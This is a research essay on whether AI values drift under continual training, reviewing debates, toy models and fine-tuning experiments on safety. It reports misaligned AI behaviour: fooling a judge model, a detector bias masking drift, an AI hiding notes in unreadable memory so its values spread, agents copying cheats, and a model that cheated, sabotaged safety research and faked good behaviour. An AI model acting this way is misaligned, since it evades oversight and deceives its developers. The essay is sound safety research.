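In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes debated several of these ideas online with another researcher. They were discussing a system much more ambitious than Composer that could invent entire fields of science without human help. Byrnes doubts that language models could ever do this. He thinks that if they could, they would need constant weight updates, and that training on what achieves results would gradually displace what they had learned by imitating people. The other researcher replied that developers could keep adding character training, so that results would never be the only thing shaping the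 model.

Byrnes answered that character training depends on what a model learned from human writing. A model that describes itself as honest tends to behave honestly because, in the text it learned from, people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. So the further a model's weights move from their state after pretraining (its initial training on human text), the less reason we have to expect character training to work. This objection applies directly to Kutasov and colleagues' most effective method, in which Claude rewrote answers to fit its constitution, because a model that no longer understood "honest" as people do would rewrite them badly.

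A developer could instead have a separate model with fixed weights judge the answers. Byrnes sees a dilemma. If training pushes hard for the judge's approval, the model will probably find answers that fool the judge. If developers allow only slight changes to limit this risk, the corrections will eventually be too weak to bring back a model that has drifted far.

A small calculation shows what these objections depend on. Suppose each day's work moves a model 0.1 further from its intended values, and character training then removes some of the total drift. The table gives the resulting drift, measured after each day's work, for three invented cases.

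| Drift removed each day | Long-run result |
| --- | --- |
| 20% of the total | Settles at 0.5 |
| A fixed 0.08 | Grows by 0.02 a day without limit |
| 20% at first, falling steadily to nothing at a distance of 4 | Settles at 0.59, but grows without limit if anything pushes it past 3.41 |

The second case is like Byrnes's weak judge, and the third is like character training that loses its effect as the model moves away from human writing. In the third case, the model could seem stable for years, then become impossible to bring back after one large change.

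Developers could limit how far a model moves from the version they tested, which would keep it within the range where character training still works. In their series, Subramani and Arike favour these limits, along with updates that people can read. These measures might be enough for most jobs, but the hardest research could require a model to change more than the limits allow.

A reader of the series suggested letting the judge keep learning too, so that it could keep up with the model it judges. This might make the judge harder to fool, but its own values could then change, and developers would need a way to check them. Mixing the original human text into later training might also slow the model's drift away from that text.

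The other researcher had also replied that people also learn a great deal just from being surprised, which doesn't push them to get results at any cost. Byrnes responded that people learn facts about the world from surprise, but not what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

Byrnes's objections apply most strongly to a system that learns for years from its own results with little new human writing. They apply less to an assistant that changes slightly at each update, because it stays much closer to its original training. Nobody has measured how far a model can move from that training before character training stops working, so developers can't yet tell how much continual training is too much.

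## The case that continual training will make values drift

Most AI alignment research is about instilling good values. Seth Herd, a co-author of Subramani and Arike's series, asks whether those values would last in a system that keeps learning. He calls this the alignment stability problem.

People seem to be an encouraging example of values staying stable through continual learning. Someone who loses their religion usually still wants to help others and changes only their view of how to do it. But Herd points out that people have to keep their values for just one fairly short life. They may manage it only because ordinary life keeps rewarding those values, for instance with the pleasure of making someone else happy.

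In long-running surveys, adults' attitudes and values moved by about 0.07 standard deviations a decade. Over a thousand years, shifts of that size would add up to 7 standard deviations if they all went the same way, but to only about 0.7 if each decade's direction were random. The stability of adult values is therefore weak evidence that values would stay stable in a system that learns for far longer, unless something keeps pulling them back toward where they started.

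### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, such as training steps or new long-term memories, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. Developers correct the misalignment they detect, so the kinds of misalignment their tests miss become more common.

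Proponents of this view compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot stays warm only while heat is concentrated in it, which is a very specific arrangement, and the random motion of molecules spreads the heat out. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so random changes should tend to destroy it. A burner keeps the pot warm only until the gas runs out, and a fixed test used to keep a system aligned may also stop working eventually. For example, when developers train a language model to get high scores from a fixed scoring program, the model ends up exploiting the program's quirks, so developers limit the training.

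The trouble with this comparison is that a model that is misaligned but passes every test is in a very specific state too. Clymer and colleagues raise this objection themselves. To answer it, they turn to a "counting argument", which makes three claims about the space of all possible weights:

- Hidden misalignment takes up far more of the space than alignment does.
- Training can move a model from one to the other without passing through weights that perform badly.
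- After enough training, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

If hidden misalignment took up 99 times as much space as alignment, a model that wandered at random through both regions would eventually be aligned only 1% of the time. But if a barrier of poor performance separated the two regions, a model that started out aligned would stay aligned. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of the three claims.

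### Two toy models of drift

Even if values drift, they may drift too slowly to matter. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that all started aligned. Each had its own probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and each was either detectable or undetectable. At every step, the simulation replaced detectable misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose attributes were drawn from the current population.

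This weeded out agents that drifted quickly. After $n$ steps, the average time an agent took to drift was roughly proportional to $n$, so the loss at each step was roughly proportional to $1/n$. Adding up these losses gives

$$A(n) \approx A(1) - c\,\ln n$$

where $A$ is the share of agents still aligned and $c$ is a constant. Alignment therefore falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and every doubling costs about the same amount. If 5 percentage points disappeared between steps 10 and 20, the next 5 would take until step 40, and a total loss of 50 points would take until step 10,240.

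Drift was much faster when few agents started out as slow drifters. The slowing effect also depends on differences between agents. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model has less variety to select from, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

In the second toy model, training weakens the detector that measures alignment. The model has four variables: the AI's capability, its alignment, and the detector's bias and noise. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, but occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

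Without noise, the reading is the true alignment plus the bias, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose each nudge lowers alignment by 0.1. Training then restores the reading to 1, but it raises alignment and bias equally, because both have the same effect on the reading.

| Stage | True alignment | Detector bias | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one nudge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
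| After the correction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| After two nudges and corrections | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| After ten nudges and corrections | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

By the end the model is only half aligned, and the detector still gives a perfect reading. Noise makes this worse, because each false alarm also trains the model to raise the reading.

When Clymer and colleagues penalized bias heavily enough, the model stayed aligned. A real detector might have the same protection if it relied on something the model needs for its work. For example, fooling a lie detector might then also distort the model's understanding of its situation and make it worse at writing code.

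Clymer and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. Most of the misalignment Clymer's team had seen resembled characters from a model's original training text or behaviour it had learned from rewards, rather than goals it had acquired by chance. Their small experiment was inconclusive. After extra training on neutral instructions, one model showed little drift, while misalignment in another rose and then fell. They leave open whether the hypothesis fits more powerful systems better.

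### How harmless training could bend towards harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training on harmless data can damage alignment even if its first steps are safe. (Max Springer led this research, not the Springer who studied overtrained models.)

Alignment seems to depend on a small part of a network. In earlier research, removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. A random change to the weights should therefore do little harm. If alignment is sensitive to only 1,000 directions out of a billion, about a millionth of the change, measured by squared length, will fall along them.

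But training doesn't move at random or in a straight line. Springer and colleagues' argument requires three conditions. Alignment depends sharply on a few directions, the new training at first pushes almost at right angles to them, and the push then turns towards them as the weights change. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

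where $\theta^*$ is the starting point, $g$ is the initial slope of the error on the new task, and $H$ describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The first term is the initial push, which almost misses the sensitive directions. The second is the bend. If $\gamma$ measures how strongly the bend affects the sensitive directions, the movement along them is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. The loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement:

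$$\text{loss} \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the bound by 16. Alignment could look safe for a while and then seem to fail suddenly, although it had been declining smoothly.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The main version assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned, though an appendix relaxes this. The functions involved must be smooth, and training must follow the new task's slope continuously, with no old examples mixed in. The bound holds only for a short period, after the bend outweighs any initial push along the sensitive directions and before the approximation breaks down.

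The proof also has a gap, because it drops an error term that can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. This could matter if the safe region is curved, because the weights might then follow the curve without any loss of safety. So the fourth-power law needs the further assumption that this error is negligible.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. Alignment did depend mainly on a few directions. The overlap with those directions distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones when they trained all the weights, but it was much less reliable when they used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. Measuring the bend itself would have taken too much computation, so the condition behind the fourth-power law remains untested.

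### When the job chooses the data

Both arguments apply whatever a model does from day to day. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three more specific ways a model's values could change during use, and people face versions of all three.

The first is through the model's work. Before release, developers can leave out training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a model that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales. It also mentions that Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

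Work seems to change people somewhat. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* describes research on people who joined the military after high school. They tended to be less agreeable (roughly, less warm and cooperative) to begin with, and five years after their service they were less agreeable than a comparison group. But agreeableness is a personality trait, not a value, and the average values of the police recruits Bardi and colleagues studied hardly changed in nine months.

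People's lives outside work limit how far a job can shift their values. Suppose a value settles at the average of what a person's experience supports, on a scale from 0 to 10. If their job supports 2, everything else supports 8, and work makes up 30% of their experience, the value settles at 6.2. A model that learned only from the job would settle at 2. People can also avoid or leave jobs that conflict with their values, while a model usually can't choose its assignments. Developers could deliberately compensate with character training, but Byrnes doubts it would keep working as a model moved further from human text.

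### When reflection reorganises values

A model might also change its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. An AI that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world, and one that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would ideally have wanted.

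Conflicts between values could trigger this kind of reflection, and so could developers. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and find that it endorses them. A continual learner could keep its conclusions from one session to the next. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that several researchers doubt that agents will question their highest goals, since an agent can work out how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile.

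People do reorganise their values, but usually only in part. Ngo thinks they balance simplicity against "conservatism", a preference for keeping the values they have. Strict utilitarianism leads to conclusions that clash with many of people's intuitions, so it appeals mostly to those who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism.

In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that people's more important values tended to be more stable. Herd similarly suggests, in a comment on *Value drift threat models*, that reflection would probably preserve only an AI system's most central goal, and might not preserve even that. An assistant that kept its concern for honesty but lost its patience and tact would still have changed a good deal.

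The post suggests how such losses could happen. People who write moral philosophy have to justify every step, so they tend to leave out things like fun. A model that revised its values in a similar way could lose whatever it wasn't thinking about. It might also regard the change, rightly or wrongly, as moral progress, the way people now regard the rejection of slavery.

Ngo gives two reasons to expect less change. Artificial networks have more capacity and data than brains, so they may have less need to simplify and could be more conservative than people. Values can also narrow. A model's general goal of acquiring resources might become a goal of acquiring only money if money is the only resource in its later training. A hidden bad goal that rarely affected a model's behaviour might disappear in a similar way.

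### When values spread between copies

People pass values to their children, friends and followers, but each person has to learn them separately. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes teaching between brains as slow and painful, and what a brain has learned dies with it. Identical digital models can learn from different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. If 10,000 copies did this for eight hours, they would accumulate 80,000 hours of experience, about as much as a person gets from 40 years of full-time work.

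Averaging changes across copies of a model would cancel some drift. If each copy's value moved by 0.1 in its own random direction, the average over 10,000 copies would typically move by only 0.001. But if all the copies shared a shift of 0.01, perhaps because users everywhere reward flattery, the average would still move by 0.01. Averaging therefore protects a model against one unusual user, but not against a bad incentive present in most of its work.

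Some values might also be better at spreading than others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, argues that an AI instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to give later instances the same aim. In Mallen's example, an AI system dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a note about it in a memory bank that people can't read. Later instances read the note, and the concern, once rare, becomes common. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear case of it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a less direct case, in which chatbot personas persuaded users to share prompts that recreate them elsewhere.

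Vaid's experiments show that bad behaviour can spread between agents, although they did not test values. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work, but 72 did when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Honest agents could stop the spread fairly easily if they objected in time. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Written notes carried over little of the effect.

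Traits can occasionally pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes research in which a model obsessed with cats produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers became obsessed with cats too. But the paper reports that the effect depends heavily on the LoRA settings and the prompts, and disappears when training changes all the weights. That makes it an unreliable way for values to spread.

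Values could also disappear as AI systems build their successors. *Value drift threat models* argues that only traits that survive every handover from one system to the next will remain. Seeking power is useful almost anywhere, so it might survive, while concern for people could change a little each time a new system interpreted it. A value with a 99% chance of surviving each handover would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Human societies face the same problem between generations, so their history may be a better comparison for a long line of AI systems than one adult with stable values.

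People differ, and they judge new ideas by the values they already have, which slows the spread of any one change. Identical copies of an AI would resist it much less. But developers, unlike a society, can return every copy to an earlier state. Mallen suggests clearing memories from time to time, or keeping several separate memory banks so that a change in one can't reach every copy.

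## What experiments show about values under further training

The case for drift is largely theoretical, but researchers have been testing what further training does to language models since at least 2023. In a typical experiment, they take a model that refuses harmful requests, train it to do something new, and check whether it still refuses. Some also test a safeguard that resembles protection, replay or self-selected experience in people.

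### Damage from harmless training

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Harmful examples weaken them much faster. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, note that as few as ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety in Qi's study.

Those experiments used a single round of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested several rounds. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights, on medicine, then law, then programming, using 5,000 examples of each and training only a LoRA add-on to the weights. Their safety score averages percentages for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding social bias. It fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. After two more subjects,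 finance and science, it was 24.9.

The starting score of 91.4 looks too high. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, the model would need about 74% on the truthfulness test to reach it, while the newer models that Bach and colleagues trained never averaged above 51% on a test of the same name. The two groups may have scored the test differently. The fall is more convincing, because a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, also fell, from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three subjects. But both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the effects of better initial training may last longer. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that started with better values kept their advantage through later training with rewards.

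### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the new data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training requests asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class.

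The effect therefore depends on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. A teacher and a saboteur might write the same flawed code, but only the saboteur would hide the flaw. The model seems to have learned about the saboteur's character as well as the code.

Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. Researchers at Anthropic found similar damage when they trained a model with rewards instead of examples to imitate. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but this did far less harm to the rest of its behaviour.

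The researchers in those experiments deliberately gave the model bad examples or a way to cheat, so the results don't show how often ordinary further training has such broad effects. But a developer can also reward cheating by accident, as the makers of Composer did.

### Protecting the directions that matter

Guo and colleagues' own method, also called SafeAnchor, is similar to protecting synapses in the brain. It finds which changes to the add-on would most affect the model's answers to 500 safety examples, then removes those changes from each training step.

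The two-weight network from earlier shows how this can work. Its "value" output depends on the sum of the two weights, and training on the "skill" pushes up only the first weight, which changes the sum. If we remove the part of that push that would change the sum, what remains raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount:

$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, -0.5)$$

Training now moves the network from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), where it has learned the skill and kept the value. Elastic weight consolidation couldn't reach that point.

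In a language model, the protection is less exact. Guo and colleagues found that about eight directions in each layer captured 90% of the sensitivity to their safety examples. SafeAnchor updates these directions after each subject and penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples. It also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and replays safety examples if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. The table gives the safety scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 91.4.

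| Method | After three subjects | After five subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | Not tested |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes conflicting changes) | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor only slightly reduced how much the model learned. After training on medicine, law and programming, the model scored 61.4 on those subjects, compared with 62.7 without a safeguard. It refused 78.4% of harmful requests that included text designed to break its refusals, while the unprotected model refused 31.2%.

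Removing the sensitive changes accounted for most of the improvement, raising the safety score from 44.2 to 79.6 in its strictest form. When Guo and colleagues stopped updating the protected directions after each subject, the final score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. Some directions that are safe at the start evidently become unsafe later, which is related to the bending that Springer, Lee and colleagues described.

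Even with every safeguard, the model lost about 2 points per subject. If that rate continued, its score would take about 19 subjects to fall as low as SafeGrad's did after five. Nobody knows whether it would continue, and Guo and colleagues warn that a long enough sequence could use up the directions in which the model can still learn.

### Choosing which examples to learn from

Another approach is to control what the model learns from, as people partly do when they choose whom they spend time with. Bach and colleagues asked which harmless examples do the most damage. They measured each example's gradient norm, which is how strongly training on it would change the weights. In the two-weight network, an example with a large error changes the weights most.

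In one experiment, researchers trained two models on 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instructions, chosen in different ways. Before training, harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen2.5 model 2.1% of the time. That rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples that pushed the model hardest, 12.7% after training on random examples, and 5.8% after training on examples that pushed it a moderate amount. The Llama 3.1 model showed the same pattern.

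The damaging examples were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classifying text, where the correct answer was much terser than the model's usual answers. So a sharp change in style may weaken refusals even when the content is harmless. Training on the examples that pushed hardest also made the models' answers more like those they gave before safety training.

Bach and colleagues then trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

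| Method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA (keeps tasks' changes apart) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Middling fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Gentlest fifth | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, since a random fifth of the examples also did less damage than the full set. But choosing which examples to use helped considerably more. The gentlest examples were the safest, but models trained on them scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks than models trained on the ones in the middle. The results varied a lot between stages, especially for Llama.

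This only loosely resembles self-selected experience, because a program chose the examples by measuring how much each would change the model, without judging what it would teach. The method also has an obvious drawback, since the examples that would change a model most may include the ones it most needs, such as corrections of a serious mistake.

### Replaying old preferences

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested replay on preferences, which are closer to values. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on six preference tasks in turn: following instructions, answering as people prefer, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Each example paired a better answer with a worse one. After each task, they added 20% of its examples to a store, then trained the model on the stored examples while it learned the next task.

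LifeAlign also concentrates training on examples the model has not yet learned. Each example counts in proportion to $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model has come to favour the better answer. An example at $s = 0.5$ therefore counts 25 times as much as one at $s = 0.9$. After each task, a consolidation step discards the smallest parts of the change to the model's weights and halves any part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks.

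The next table shows the scores another language model gave after all six tasks, and the average change in scores on earlier tasks since the model being trained first learned them.

| Method | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Ordinary replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks together | 57.0 | Does not apply |

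Ordinary replay helped but didn't prevent forgetting. Adding the consolidation step alone raised the final score to 55.6 and nearly eliminated forgetting, while adding the weighting alone raised the score only to 51.8. So replay worked best when combined with something like protection, which may also be true of the cortex. The method also did well with the tasks in reverse order and with two other models, although there was still slight forgetting with Mistral.

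These scores measure whether a model still writes the sort of answer that people preferred. They can't show whether a model that still writes admirable answers about honesty would hide a mistake in its own work, because none of the six tasks gave it work to do.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The third human stabiliser is experience that people generate for themselves. Its nearest counterpart in AI training is on-policy data, which the model being trained has itself produced. To explain why this might reduce forgetting, researchers use a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's answers have shifted. If the old model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the new one gives it with probability $q_i$, the divergence is

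$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose a model has to name an even digit and has only two answers, "4" (75% of the time) and "8" (25%). If training changes these to 65% and 35%, the divergence is

$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.65} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.35} \approx 0.02$$

If training instead changes them to 5% and 95%, the divergence is about 1.70. It would be zero if nothing changed. Both answers are correct, so the model is equally good at the task in all three cases, but the change to 5% and 95% moves it much further from the original model.

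How far the model moves depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. If those answers always say "8", it will move a long way without becoming more accurate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Since "4" and "8" earn the same reward, training does not, on average, push the model to change how often it gives each.

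*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether a model forgets less when further training changes its answers less. The researchers trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The KL divergence on the digits, which measures how far the network's answers shifted, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about the clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose, from the correct labels, those that kept the divergence as small as possible. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the answers shifted, regardless of the training method.

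The link between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning left those abilities nearly unchanged.

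### Learning from the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found much the same with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one new task and measured how much accuracy it lost on others, including two sets of safety tests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

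| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues traced the difference mainly to on-policy data. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Supervised training still caused forgetting when it used answers the original model had produced before training began, but caused little or none when the model produced fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data. This is encouraging for a system like Composer, which learns from interactions with its current version.

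The results are less consistent on why on-policy data helps. In two of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only about 27% of the variation. Some methods that changed the model's answers more also caused less forgetting. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did. Byrnes worries about this situation, in which a model has to move far from its original training.

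### When the model is its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a model learn from examples while still producing its own answers. One copy of the model, the student, gets only a question and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, gets the question and an expert's answer to it. Training adjusts the student towards what the teacher would have written at each point in the student's answer. Character training can work in a similar way, with a description of the character in place of the expert's answer.

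After ordinary supervised training on science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.2% on them, but its average on six older tests fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. With self-distillation, it scored 70.2% on the science questions and averaged 64.5% on the older tests. One of those tests, TruthfulQA, comes closest to measuring a value because it tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 47.9% to 36.8% with supervised training, but only to 46.5% with self-distillation. In a longer experiment with self-distillation, the model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised training.

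Training was sensitive to the choice of teacher, which clearly illustrates the problem of shifting standards. A teacher with fixed weights was stable but didn't benefit from what the student learned. When the teacher used the student's current weights, small random errors compounded and training broke down. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's.

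In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that even a fixed teacher may not be enough to preserve a model's earlier abilities. They tested a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which the teacher sees extra information such as a solution or feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With a fixed teacher, its score on competition mathematics rose from 33% to 56%, then fell back to 34% by the end of the sequence. Its tool-use score ended at 10%, compared with 49% before any of this training. With a teacher that followed the student more quickly, the model collapsed after the third subject. A standard form of reinforcement learning made smaller gains at first but left the model better than it started in every category.

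The two-answer example suggests why. A teacher that has just read a solution ending in "8" will favour "8", although "4" is just as good, and the student will learn to favour it too. Training also copies the teacher's phrasing and formatting at every word. The data are on-policy because the answers come from the student, but training the student to match the teacher can still change it a lot. Wang and colleagues didn't test the exact method that Shenfeld and colleagues used, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Together, they make it unsafe to assume that on-policy data alone prevents forgetting.

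A broader comparison from July 2026 turned common language-model tests into sequences that introduced new subjects and made old facts outdated. Methods that revise a model's prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Self-distillation built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced them best, though it was vulnerable to noisy rewards. Methods that compress the context saved computation but did little to improve learning. The comparison concerned competence and knowledge, but a similar trade-off could affect values, because a method that preserves what a model has learned may also preserve what its developers need to correct.

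### What the scores leave out

Most of these experiments measured refusals or skills rather than values. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, teaching a model to begin with a refusal. If so, refusing may be closer to a habit than to a concern for the people who could be harmed. Losing the habit is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped caring about harm, if it ever did. A model could also keep refusing without being honest.

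Refusing more often isn't always better. Bach and colleagues started their training sequence with general instructions partly to reduce excessive refusals. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Under SafeAnchor's safety score formula, a model that gets 90 for refusals, 60 for truthfulness and 90 for lack of bias scores 80 overall. Its overall score would stay at 80 if refusals and lack of bias rose to 100 while truthfulness fell to 40.

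The comparison with self-selected experience has limits too. In these experiments the model produced its own answers, but researchers chose the questions and the rewards. People protect their values largely by choosing which experiences to take on, and none of these experiments gave a model that choice.

The rewards also had little to do with values. Getting better at arithmetic doesn't require a model to become less honest, so the training put no strong pressure on its honesty. On-policy training seems to preserve abilities unrelated to the new rewards, but it may do nothing to preserve a value that conflicts with those rewards. Anthropic's experiment with cheating also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own behaviour, and the model still got worse.

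The evidence doesn't fully support any of the three views. Unprotected training can quickly damage safety behaviour, as supporters of frozen weights would expect. But safeguards greatly reduced the damage in every group of models tested, so continual training doesn't have to be as destructive as the unprotected results suggest. Whether small changes eventually add up to serious drift remains largely untested, because the experiments trained models on only three to six tasks in sequence.

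### A test of values over many updates

Short experiments can't detect slow drift. Suppose each update lowered an honesty score by 0.1 points. After five updates the loss would be 0.5 points, which is less than the typical difference of about 1 point between repeated runs of SafeAnchor. After 200 updates it would be 20 points. A model on Composer's five-hour cycle would reach 200 updates in about six weeks.

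A better experiment would start with many copies of one capable model and give each a different job for several hundred updates. Some jobs should reward small departures from the model's values, such as overstating the hours it worked or exaggerating to close a sale. One group of copies would keep its weights frozen and learn through notes. Others would train continually, either with no safeguard or with protection, replay, or regular character training. Another group could choose among its assignments, which would test self-selection directly.

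The tests should put the copies in unfamiliar situations and record what they do as well as what they say. For example, a copy that had worked in sales might be working on a scientific analysis and find an error that nobody else would notice, but admitting it would mean failing the task. Researchers should write new situations throughout the experiment and keep them out of the training data, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in familiar scenarios poorly predicted its behaviour in others.

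With many copies, researchers could measure how much average honesty changed and how well the copies kept their rank order in honesty. Testing the copies at least three times, including after the bad incentives had stopped, would show whether their honesty returned to a baseline, as most adults' survey answers do, or whether the changes from the job persisted.

Researchers should deliberately start some copies with a bad value, such as a slight willingness to deceive users for the users' own good, and then try to correct it under each safeguard. Developers need to know how hard it is to remove a bad value as well as how hard it is to lose a good one, and they can't learn how hard removal is from experiments that start only with well-behaved models.
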